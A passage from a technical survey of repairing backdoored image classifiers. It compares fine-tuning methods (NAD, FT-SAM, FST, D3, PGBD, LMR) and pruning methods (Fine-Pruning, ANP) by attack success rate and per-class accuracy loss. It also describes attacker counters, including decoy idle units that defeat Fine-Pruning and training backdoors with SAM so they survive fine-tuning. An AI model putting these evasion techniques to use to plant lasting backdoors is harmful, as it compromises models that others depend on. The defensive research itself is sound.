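| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | fine-pruning | 2.23% | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
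| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | fine-pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB | Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

The largest single-class loss in the study comes from ANP on CIFAR-100 with a white-square trigger. The repair cut the ASR from 88.93% to 5.73% and lowered overall clean accuracy by 1.91 points, but the network got 52 fewer of the 100 test images in one class right. That class accounts for only 0.52 of the 1.91 points. The next-worst class lost about 24 points.

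When D3 repaired the Input-Aware network, gains in some classes more than cancelled losses in others. The repair was excellent by the usual measures, with almost no successful attacks and a 0.72-point rise in clean accuracy. Yet in each of the three runs, some class lost between 24 and 26 points. The 20 worst classes lost 11.13 points on average, which alone would lower overall accuracy by about 2.2 points, so the other 80 must have gained nearly four points each on average.

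Overall accuracy held steady or rose in 27 of the 48 combinations. In the eight of these on CIFAR-10, no class lost more than 2.9 points. In the 19 on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, the worst-hit class lost between 5.3 and 25.2 points. Steady overall accuracy is therefore fairly good evidence that every class is intact when there are ten classes, but poor evidence when there are 43 or 100.

When Song and colleagues moved the target of the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-100 to class 3 or class 6, D3 still produced a small overall gain and a tail loss of 11 to 13 points. After ANP repaired a WaNet backdoor, the tail loss depended on the network architecture, at 2.63 points for VGG19-BN and 15.42 for PreActResNet18. In a separate test with clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, one unit-removal method lowered accuracy by 2.05 points overall and 13.80 in the worst class against LC, but barely lowered either figure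 against SIG.

### Damage to the target class

A repair may do particular damage to accuracy on the target class. If that class is "airplane", the backdoor and the real features of an airplane both lead to the same answer, so removing one might weaken the other. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. Editing the later layers of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, with the known trigger as a guide, reduced the ASR from 94.53% to zero and overall clean accuracy from 70.5% to 65.49%. Accuracy on the target class also fell to zero, because the edited network no longer gave that answer for any image, triggered or clean.

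Training on clean images can unintentionally reverse a low ASR of this kind. In another test, Hsieh and colleagues edited a VGG16 network without using the trigger, and again both the ASR and the target-class accuracy fell to zero. When they briefly trained the network on clean images to recover the lost class, target-class accuracy rose to 57.83% and the ASR to 92.17%. The editing had suppressed the target class but left the backdoor largely in place.

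Song and colleagues checked how often the target class loses the most accuracy after a repair. In 36 of their 48 combinations, it did not lose the most in any run. With the WaNet attack on GTSRB, no repair method lowered accuracy on the target class, but other classes lost up to 16 points. An evaluator who checks only the target class would miss most of the serious losses.

In five combinations, however, the target class was the worst-hit class in every run, and all five used ANP, including the one with the 52-point loss. In this study, ANP switched units off without any further training, whereas fine-pruning retrained the network after removing units. Some of the units ANP switched off were probably used both for the backdoor and for recognizing the target class, and retraining would probably have restored the class.

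The worst-hit classes also vary by repair method, so there is no fixed group of fragile classes to watch. For each pair of methods, Song and colleagues compared the fifth of classes that each method harmed most, dividing the number of classes in both groups by the number in at least one. The median was 0.22, where 1 means identical groups. Two random groups of 20 from 100 classes would score about 0.11, so the methods agree only a little more than chance.

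### How much of the loss is noise

Accuracy on a single class is much noisier than overall accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so each image changes its class's accuracy by one percentage point. GTSRB has 12,630 test images, according to *Co-domain Embedding using Deep Quadruplet Networks for Unseen Traffic Sign Recognition* (2017), an average of about 294 per class, but the smallest classes have only 60.

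Picking out the worst class makes the problem more serious, because the class that looks worst does so partly by chance. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studies similar measures of how unevenly a model performs across groups of people. It shows that those based on the most extreme group overstate the true differences on average, especially when some groups are small.

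A rough calculation gives the size of the effect on CIFAR-100. Suppose a repair changes the outcome for 20 of the 100 test images in every class, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. No class has actually become harder for the network, but the net change for a class has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points. Among 100 classes, the largest apparent loss will typically be about 11 points, and the tail loss will be about 6 points.

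The table's worst-class loss of 13.67 and tail loss of 7.05 for fine-tuning are not far above those values, so much of the loss could be due to chance. Chance cannot explain the 52-point loss under ANP. It probably cannot explain the 25-point loss under D3 either, since even 40 random changes per class would produce a worst-class loss of only about 16 points.

The three runs give less protection against chance than they seem to, because they all start from the same backdoored network and use the same test images. If that network happened to do unusually well on the test images of one class, that class will tend to show a loss after every repair. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in random seed yet are more than a percentage point apart in test accuracy, and it attributes almost all of this gap to the limited size of the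 test set. It tests whether a high-scoring seed is really better by splitting the test set and checking whether the advantage on one part carries over to the other. An evaluator can do the same for a repair by finding the worst class on half of the test images and measuring its loss on the other half.

The study also tested only small images, and its CIFAR-100 networks were only 64% to 70% accurate before repair. The problem would probably be harder to see with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, because each class would count for less in the average, but Song and colleagues did not test that.

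### Repairing a network that never had a backdoor

Some of the damage may have nothing to do with the backdoor. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed half the weights from ordinary ImageNet networks. Average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. They trained 30 networks for each setting and tested each class separately at the 5% level. This would flag about 50 classes by chance, so most of the 170 differences were probably real. A repair that removes units could harm particular classes for the same reason.

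Song and colleagues repaired only backdoored networks, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy loss comes from removing the backdoor and how much comes from the repair procedure itself. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to run the same repair on the clean control. If ANP also lowered a clean network's accuracy on class 0 by 50 points, the shared units suggested above would not explain the drop.

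The control also guards against mistaking the effect of further training for a benefit of the repair. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that the benchmark's standard settings leave WaNet and Input-Aware networks under-trained, because training ends before the learning rate is reduced. Further training during a repair then raises their clean accuracy, as it does for a network trained on the same schedule without a backdoor. This may partly explain why fine-pruning gained 5.17 points on the Input-Aware network in the table, which had the lowest starting accuracy of the nine. Such gains could also have offset some of D3's losses.

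The loss on a clean network also matters to an owner deciding whether to run a repair at all. If the network has a backdoor with probability *p*, Xu and colleagues give the expected cost as:

(1 − *p*) × (loss on a clean network) + *p* × (loss on a backdoored network)

For an owner who thinks a backdoor is unlikely, the first term dominates. Across seven methods, the average accuracy loss on clean CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, so this term is not always small. Abad and colleagues recommend that every defence paper report clean accuracy when no backdoor is present.

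### What to report about clean images

A report on a repair should include:

- overall clean accuracy before and after, on images that nobody used for training or repair;
- accuracy on every class before and after, with the number of test images in each;
- the worst-class loss, with the name of the class, and the tail loss, with the share of classes it covers;
- the loss on the target class, even if another class did worse;
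- the result of each run separately, preferably for several independently trained backdoored networks, and whether the same class came out worst each time;
- the same figures for a clean control after the same repair;
- the size of the clean set and how many images of each class it contained.

An owner could measure all of this without knowing the trigger, except for the target-class loss and the clean control, but would have difficulty finding enough images. A clean set of 2,500 images for CIFAR-100 contains about 25 per class, so misclassifying one more image lowers the measured accuracy for its class by about four percentage points. Any image the owner sets aside for measurement also can't be used for the repair.

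## Repair by further training on clean images

The simplest repair is plain fine-tuning, which continues training the backdoored network on the clean set with its correct labels, usually updating every weight. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Runs have no standard length but are short. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) ran their own variant for 10 passes over the clean set on CIFAR-10 and 15 on other data sets.

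Nothing in this procedure refers to the trigger. Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write down what a repairer would minimise if the trigger were available:

(loss on clean images, with correct labels) − (loss on triggered images, with the target class as label)

The second term is the backdoor loss, which is low while the backdoor works. It is subtracted, so raising it lowers the objective. Plain fine-tuning minimises only the first term, so it weakens a backdoor only as a side effect of changing weights the trigger also depends on.

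Further training on clean images is sometimes enough to remove a backdoor. Min and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC attacks at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They also tried linear probing, which retrains only the final layer. At poisoning rates of 10% and above (5% for LC), linear probing brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. At lower rates, both methods failed. With BadNets at 1%, for example, plain fine-tuning only reduced the ASR from 100% to 99.83%.

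To find out why, Min and colleagues plotted the features that reach the final layer. When 10% of the training images were poisoned with the Blended trigger, triggered images formed a cluster separate from real images of the target class, airplane. The final layer can then learn to recognise airplanes without assigning the triggered images to that class. At 1%, the triggered images lay among the real airplanes, so almost any final layer that recognises airplanes will also classify triggered images as airplanes. Removing the backdoor then requires changing the earlier layers, and plain fine-tuning changed them too little.

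### Why plain fine-tuning stalls

Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a network little if it already fits the clean set. They compared two networks with LC backdoors. The network with 5% poisoning classified 99% of the clean set correctly before the repair, and fine-tuning barely altered its units' activations. The one with 10% poisoning classified only 92% correctly, and its activations changed much more.

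For each image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is proportional in size to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that class. The gradient is therefore fifty times smaller for an image with *p* = 99% than for one with *p* = 50%.

The LC comparison is unusual, though. The 10% poisoning altered every airplane in the training set, so most of the clean images the network misclassified were probably airplanes. Fine-tuning then had to teach the network to recognize airplanes again from real features, which most attacks do not require.

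Wei and colleagues' tests of plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 provide better support. All of them used 10% poisoning and a 5% clean set. The table combines their main results with the VGG19-BN figures from the supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025). LF is an attack with a smooth, full-image trigger. Every network in the table had an ASR of at least 89% before repair.

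| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18: clean accuracy before | PreAct-ResNet18: ASR after | VGG19-BN: clean accuracy before | VGG19-BN: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 84.48% | 2.37% | 83.48% | 4.28% |
| Input-Aware | 90.67% | 1.72% | 88.66% | 13.08% |
| WaNet | 91.25% | 17.10% | 84.58% | 5.72% |
| BadNets | 91.32% | 1.48% | 90.42% | 27.59% |
| SSBA | 92.88% | 74.79% | 90.85% | 70.22% |
| LF | 93.19% | 78.44% | attack failed | |
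| Blended | 93.47% | 96.11% | 91.91% | 86.82% |

Fine-tuning worked on the networks that were worst at classifying clean images and failed on the best ones. On VGG19-BN, the higher a network's clean accuracy, the higher its remaining ASR, and this held across all six networks. The attacks differ in other ways too, so this is only a correlation, but Wu and colleagues' explanation predicts it. It also makes the successes against the benchmark's under-trained WaNet and Input-Aware networks less impressive, because repair might work much less well on fully trained versions.

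The same pattern may explain a large disagreement between studies. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues also fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a 1% BadNets backdoor, but their ASR fell to 8.43%, while Min and colleagues' was 99.83%. Their network started with 92.34% clean accuracy, and Min and colleagues' started with 94.52%.

Wei and colleagues looked at the stall from another angle. They fine-tuned four backdoored networks using all the clean data available, to rule out a shortage of images as the cause. They then measured both losses along the straight line from the original weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

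θ(*t*) = θ₀ + *t*(θ₁ − θ₀), for *t* from 0 to 2

For WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA, the clean loss fell steadily between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, where fine-tuning had stopped, while the backdoor loss stayed flat. Beyond *t* = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the network in a useful direction, but not far enough.

They offer a rough reason. If θ₀ is a minimum of the backdoor loss, the slope there is zero, and the loss grows approximately with the square of the distance:

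backdoor loss at θ(*t*) − backdoor loss at θ₀ ≈ (*t*²/2) · (θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀ *H* (θ₁ − θ₀)

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss at θ₀. Doubling the distance from θ₀ quadruples the increase in this loss. The approximation holds only near θ₀. Because the attacker's training minimised the clean and backdoor losses together, θ₀ need not be an exact minimum of either.

### Imitating a fine-tuned copy: NAD

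Neural attention distillation (NAD), from 2021, was an early attempt to get more out of fine-tuning. The repairer first fine-tunes a copy of the network, which becomes the teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on the clean set to classify correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps. An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image, and the repairer computes it by summing the squared activations of all the layer's channels. With both maps scaled to length 1, the loss is:

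cross-entropy + β × (sum over layers of the distance between the student's map and the teacher's)

NAD assumes that the teacher reacts less to the trigger than the student does. If fine-tuning stalled on the teacher, the student learns to imitate a network that still has the backdoor. Later tests found exactly this. In the table, taken from Wei and colleagues' paper and its supplement, NAD's results are close to those of plain fine-tuning for most attacks. (FT-SAM and D3 are described below.)

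| Data set and attack | Plain fine-tuning: ASR | NAD: ASR | FT-SAM: ASR | D3: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 96.11% | 97.69% | 11.61% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, LF | 78.44% | 47.83% | 6.89% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA | 74.79% | 77.40% | 3.20% | 0.81% |
| CIFAR-10, average of seven attacks | 38.86% | 37.20% | 3.91% | 0.46% |
| GTSRB, Blended | 100.00% | 100.00% | 68.74% | 0.54% |
| GTSRB, SSBA | 99.10% | 99.39% | 40.12% | 0.06% |
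| GTSRB, average of six attacks | 52.38% | 48.84% | 18.37% | 0.10% |

NAD can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. In Amula and colleagues' tests at 1% poisoning, it cut the ASR of a CIFAR-10 Blended backdoor to 3.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.06% to 80.79%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, and the ASR was still at least 65%.

### Training at disturbed weights: FT-SAM

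Zhu, Wei and colleagues introduced FT-SAM in 2023, after observing that the units most involved in a backdoor often have large weights. The method fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a general training technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low when something disturbs them. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient *g* of the clean loss at the current weights θ, and find the disturbance ε = ρ·*g*/‖*g*‖. To a first approximation, this is the change of size ρ that raises the clean loss most.
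2. Compute the gradient again at θ + ε, and use it to update the original weights: θ ← θ − η·∇*L*(θ + ε), where η is the learning rate.

FT-SAM also scales the disturbance ε so that larger weights move further. The clean loss at θ + ε can be substantial even when the loss at θ is nearly zero, so the network keeps receiving large updates after plain fine-tuning would have stalled.

FT-SAM was a clear advance on CIFAR-10, where it reduced average ASR to 3.91% and kept the highest clean accuracy of any method in Wei and colleagues' comparison, 92.46%. It did less well in other tests. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, Amula and colleagues measured an ASR after FT-SAM of 49.67% for Blended and 88.12% for Trojan, a patch attack. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR never fell below 67%. According to the supplement, the original FT-SAM experiments used a Blended overlay with a mixing weight of 0.1, half the benchmark's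 setting, which helps to explain why later figures for that attack are worse.

FT-SAM depends on the backdoor being easier to disturb than the network's ordinary abilities. An attacker who controls training can counter this by using SAM too. Wei and colleagues trained backdoored networks this way to help the backdoor survive larger changes to the weights. At the strongest setting they tried, the ASR after FT-SAM was 54.79% for BadNets and 91.93% for Blended.

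### Moving the final layer away from its old weights: FST and D3

Feature shift tuning (FST), Min and colleagues' own method, forces the earlier layers to change by taking away the final layer they worked with. The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features. Let *W*₀ be its original weights and *W* its new ones. FST replaces *W* with random values, then trains the whole network to minimise

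cross-entropy + α·⟨*W*, *W*₀⟩, with ‖*W*‖ held equal to ‖*W*₀‖

The inner product ⟨*W*, *W*₀⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding weights. It is large when the new layer weights the features in the same way as the old one, so the penalty pushes the two layers apart. The earlier layers then have to change their features to suit the new final layer. Without the fixed length, training could make the inner product ever more negative just by enlarging *W*.

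Min and colleagues developed FST from two simpler versions, which they tested on four attacks at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%. The first version started from a random final layer and trained the whole network, which reduced the average ASR from 89.94% to 52.60%. The second froze the random layer and trained only the earlier ones, which reduced the average ASR to 15.11% but lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. A random layer that trains freely can apparently drift back towards the old solution. The penalty in FST prevents this while still letting the layer learn.

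Across 19 CIFAR-10 backdoors, with poisoning rates of 5% or less and a clean set of 2%, FST left an average ASR of 0.52% and reduced clean accuracy from 94.06% to 93.07%. On GTSRB the average ASR was 0.41%. FST also cut the ASR of Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to mix triggered and clean features, from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, with a transformer, the average ASR was 0.19%, but clean accuracy fell by more than five points. The penalty did little there. Random re-initialisation alone left an ASR of 1.90% and slightly better clean accuracy.

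Distance-driven detoxification (D3), from Wei and colleagues, makes the distance from the starting weights an explicit goal. It minimises

−‖*W* − *W*₀‖ + λ·max(0, clean loss − ε), again with ‖*W*‖ = ‖*W*₀‖

The main experiments use λ = 10 and ε = 0.1. While the clean loss is below ε, the second term is zero, and training changes only the final layer, moving it as far from *W*₀ as possible. Once the clean loss exceeds ε, the second term trains the whole network to reduce it. The earlier layers therefore change only to offset the increase in clean loss caused by changing the final layer.

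D3 and FST push the final layer in the same direction. If both sets of weights have length *C*, then

‖*W* − *W*₀‖² = 2*C*² − 2⟨*W*, *W*₀⟩

so increasing the distance and decreasing the inner product are the same thing. The methods differ in the starting point, which is random for FST and the old weights for D3, and in D3's tolerance for a small clean loss. Wei and colleagues' supplement treats FST as a special case of a more general D3 that can move any layer by any measure of distance. When they moved one layer at a time in a PreAct-ResNet18, every choice removed the backdoors, but moving a middle layer cost more clean accuracy.

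D3 has the lowest averages in the table above, and it worked at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. It doesn't require knowing the target class, and it left an average ASR of 1.14% against four all-to-all attacks. Against the strongest setting of backdoors trained with SAM to resist fine-tuning, it left an ASR of 1.24% for BadNets and 2.74% for Blended. FST left 4.01% and 12.64%, which is also much better than FT-SAM.

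Both methods assume that training on the clean set can restore the network's useful behavior after the final layer's weights have changed. D3 is also sensitive to λ, its strength setting. When Wei and colleagues raised λ from 10 to 40 on the Blended network, clean accuracy rose from 92.29% to 92.78%, but the ASR rose from 0.22% to 23.36%. An owner without the trigger could not measure the ASR and would see only the higher accuracy.

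A trigger that resembles a real feature of the target class would be harder for FST and D3 to remove, because any final layer that recognises the class needs that feature. Most triggers in these tests are patches, overlays, warps or noise unrelated to the class. A low ASR straight after fine-tuning also does not show how quickly the backdoor would return with more training, so that needs a separate test.

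### Steering activations away from the target class: PGBD

Prototype guided backdoor defense (PGBD), from Amula and colleagues, uses the target class to direct the further training. It assumes that a trigger moves an image's activations from its own class towards the target class. The defender cannot observe that movement without the trigger, but can estimate its direction from clean images.

For each class *c*, the repairer computes a prototype *P*(*c*), which is roughly the average activation of the class's clean images in the last convolutional layer. The direction to guard against is *V*(*c*) = *P*(target) − *P*(*c*). Amula and colleagues compared this estimate with the direction in which real triggers moved images, and the two matched well in the last layers.

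For an image with activations *f*(*x*), the distance from its own prototype is *L*ₚ = ‖*f*(*x*) − *P*(*c*)‖. The gradient of *L*ₚ with respect to the activations points from the prototype to the image. PGBD minimises

cross-entropy + λ·cos(∇*L*ₚ, *V*(*c*))

The cosine is close to 1 when an image is on the side of its class nearest the target. A frog image whose features are slightly like an airplane's therefore gets a penalty, and training moves it to the other side of the frog cluster. Computing the directions in the feature space of DINO, a large pre-trained image network, is optional and preserves more clean accuracy.

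The basic version finds the target class with Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern for each class that makes the classifier assign every image to that class. The weakness of this search is that it assumes a single shared trigger and a single target. A second version, NT-PGBD, avoids this weakness by treating each class in turn as the target. Averaged over data sets, NT-PGBD reduced the ASR of an all-to-all BadNets attack from 85.06% to 1.04%. The basic version reduced it to 1.75%, but it needed the attacker's mapping from true to target classes, which the researchers supplied. Cycling through the classes takes longer, with about 100 passes on CIFAR-100 compared with 30 on CIFAR-10.

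PGBD's most distinctive tests use everyday objects as triggers. Amula and colleagues trained face classifiers, each on ten celebrities, with sunglasses, a tattoo or a face mask as the trigger. The sunglasses were real and varied from photo to photo, and the masks were added with several photo filters.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after FT-SAM | ASR after PGBD | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after PGBD |
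|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86.19% | 25.97% | 4.97% | 93.33% | 71.67% |
| Tattoo | 72.10% | 9.23% | 2.40% | 78.40% | 86.53% |
| Mask | 99.69% | 48.19% | 3.33% | 69.23% | 63.46% |

The sunglasses backdoor almost disappeared, but clean accuracy fell by more than 21 points, which few owners of a face classifier would accept. On CIFAR-10, PGBD left an ASR between 0.31% and 6.76% for six standard attacks and lowered clean accuracy by up to nine points. Tiny ImageNet was harder: the ASR stayed between 14% and 21%, and clean accuracy fell from about 57% to between 41% and 49%. The prototypes may be less reliable with 200 classes and few clean images of each, though the researchers also point to the low poisoning rate of 1%.

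### Widening the margin to the target class: Logit-Margin Repulsion

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents LMR, a method that works on the network's final scores, or logits. A trigger succeeds when it raises the target class's score above all the others. On clean images, LMR tries to keep that score well below the highest one, so that a trigger has to raise it further to succeed.

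To find the target class, LMR trains a copy of the network to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is close to random. This damages ordinary recognition more than the backdoor, so the copy tends to favour the target class. LMR then picks the class to which the copy assigns the highest average log-probability. According to the supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), this was correct in every test, across 11 attacks and five combinations of network and data set. However, the rule always picks exactly one class, so it would also name a target for a clean network, and it cannot identify every target class in an all-to-all attack.

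The first phase of the repair then combines three losses. Let *t* be the suspected target class, *y* the true class and *z* the scores:

- Ordinary cross-entropy, but only for images whose true class is not *t*.
- For those same images, max(0, *z*(*t*) − (highest other score) + 3). This is zero once the target class trails the leader by at least 3.
- A quarter of max(0, (highest wrong score) − *z*(*y*) + 0.5), which keeps the true class ahead of its competitors.

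For an image of a cat that scores 9 for "cat" and 7 for "airplane", the second loss is 7 − 9 + 3 = 1, and training pushes the scores apart. If "airplane" had scored 5, the loss would be zero.

The first phase damages recognition of the target class, so a second phase restores it. The repairer finds the features whose connections to class *t* changed most, disconnects them from the final layer, and fine-tunes normally. Disconnecting them makes it harder for the fine-tuning to rebuild the backdoor.

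Yang and colleagues support the method with a bound that is correct but doesn't explain the results. If a trigger can raise the target class's score relative to its strongest competitor by at most *B*, and every clean image from another class has a margin of at least *B*, the trigger can never make the target class win. The repairer cannot compute *B* without the trigger. Also, according to the supplement, clean images already had typical margins of 6 to 8 before the repair, when the trigger still overcame them, so a required margin of 3 cannot be what stops it. The supplement's measurements suggest that the repair works because the trigger's effect on the features shrinks during the first phase. Why training on clean scores causes this remains unclear.

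With a clean set of about 100 images, LMR reduced the average ASR of nine CIFAR-10 backdoors from 96.80% to 0.53%, while clean accuracy fell by only half a point. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR fell from 94.18% to 0.68%. LMR also worked on backdoors that stay dormant until the owner compresses the network. One that appears only after the weights are rounded to 8 bits had an ASR of 99.73% without the repair and 0.47% with it. Yang and colleagues compared LMR with NAD and several methods that remove units or train against a stand-in for the trigger, but not with FT-SAM, FST, D3 or PGBD, so it is unclear whether LMR improves on the best of these. They also drew the clean images from the test set, and owners of a downloaded network may not have comparable images.

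For the Blended trigger, a network can have a low ASR after LMR and still misclassify many triggered images. After the repair, a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet subset had an ASR of 0.91% and a clean accuracy of 94.00%, but it classified only 67.58% of triggered images correctly. Before the repair, the ASR was 100%, yet the network classified 8.33% of triggered images, or one in twelve, correctly, so the count must include images that already belonged to the target class. Without them, robust accuracy after the repair would be about 65%. Testing a cleanly trained network on the same triggered images would show how much of the loss comes from the overlay obscuring the picture and how much from the remaining backdoor.

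## Repair by finding and disabling the units that carry the backdoor

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a network. Pruning is more selective. The repairer tries to find the units that carry the backdoor and switch them off, such as the few that responded to the trigger in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced a way to measure how strongly a trigger affects each unit, the trigger-activated change (TAC). Let *a*ₖ(*x*) be the activation of unit *k* on image *x*, and *T*(*x*) the same image with the trigger. Then:

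TAC(*k*) = average over test images of ‖*a*ₖ(*T*(*x*)) − *a*ₖ(*x*)‖

A convolutional channel outputs a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image, so the double bars stand for the size of the difference between two grids. Zheng and colleagues found that in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels in some layers had a far higher TAC than the rest.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) averages the signed difference instead, so increases on some images can cancel decreases on others. With either version, a high TAC means only that the trigger changes the unit's activation, and that change may have no effect on later layers.

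Only an evaluator can compute TAC, because the formula requires *T*, which the repairer does not know. The repairer has to score units using the weights and perhaps some clean images, and hope that the highest scores go to the units with the highest TAC.

### A layer of ten units

Here is an invented layer. The repairer sees only the scores, where higher means more suspicious.

| Unit | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
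|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| TAC | 8.0 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Units A and C carry most of the backdoor. B has a high score but hardly reacts to the trigger. D reacts to the trigger and also helps to recognise animals. The repairer removes every unit whose score exceeds a threshold:

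| Threshold | Units removed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | none | 98% | 94% |
| 2.8 | A | 71% | 94% |
| 2.2 | A, B | 70% | 90% |
| 1.6 | A, B, C | 4% | 89% |
| 1.25 | A, B, C, D | 1% | 78% |
| 0.5 | all ten | 0% or 100% | 10% |

With all ten units removed, the network predicts the same class for every image, so the ASR is 100% if that class is the target and 0% otherwise.

An evaluator who ranked the units by TAC would remove A and C and keep B, which would avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy. The repairer sees only the last column. A cautious repairer would stop after removing A, because removing B lowers clean accuracy by four points, leaving a backdoor that works on 71% of triggered images. Choosing the threshold without seeing the ASR is a problem for all these methods and is covered in a later section.

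### Low activation on clean images: Fine-Pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes units that clean images rarely activate. The repairer runs the clean set through the network and records the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer. They then remove units one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen limit.

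Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The first removes units that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which leaves clean accuracy and the ASR unchanged. The second removes units that respond only to the trigger, so the ASR falls. The third removes units the model needs to classify clean inputs, so clean accuracy falls too.

The method was tested on backdoored networks that recognize faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been removed, because so many units were idle. Stopping when clean accuracy had dropped by about four points reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the traffic-sign attack, which makes it harder to defend against.

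Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat their own method. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle units, trains the backdoor into those that remain, and then puts the idle units back with lower biases to keep them idle. A repairer who prunes by activation removes these idle units first. On the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the attack success rate (ASR) dropped. On the spoken-digit network, reducing the ASR to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55 points instead of four.

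One repair is to prune the network and then fine-tune it on clean data. Pruning removes units that output zero on every clean image, which fine-tuning leaves unchanged because they receive no gradient. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into active units, pruning misses them, but fine-tuning can change them. For the ordinary spoken-digit backdoor, the attack success rate (ASR) was 43.5% after fine-tuning alone and 2.0% after both steps. For the decoy version, it was 52.0% after fine-tuning alone and 0.0% after both. The combination was less successful on traffic signs, where the ASR was still 28.8% for the ordinary attack and 36.6% for the decoy version.

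### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights: ANP

Wu and Wang (2021) introduced adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. The method exploits a weakness they found in backdoored networks. They multiplied each unit's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε, and chose the values that did the most damage to clean classification. Under the same limit ε, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class, although no image carried a trigger.

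According to Wu and Wang, a backdoor unit is nearly inactive on clean images, but a small change in its weights and bias can activate it. The unit then pushes the network towards the target class, as it would if the trigger were present.

ANP gives each unit a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. Writing *L* for the loss on clean images, *w* for the weights and *b* for the biases, it solves:

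minimise over *m*: α·*L*(*m*·*w*, *b*) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of *L*((*m* + δ)·*w*, (1 + ξ)·*b*)

The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second is the loss after the most harmful disturbance, so lowering it favours masks that shrink the sensitive units. The procedure is:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. On a batch of clean images, take one gradient step that increases the loss to find δ and ξ.
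3. With δ and ξ fixed, adjust the mask to reduce the combined loss, and keep every value between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for 2,000 rounds in the main experiments.
5. Remove every unit whose mask value is below 0.2, and leave all other units as they were.

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output and can cancel the disturbance. In those networks, ANP disturbs and masks the normalisation's scale and shift parameters instead.

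A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 units, so ANP can find its masks with few images. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the ASR below 1% for five of six backdoors and to 3.98% for the sixth, a clean-label attack. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 points.

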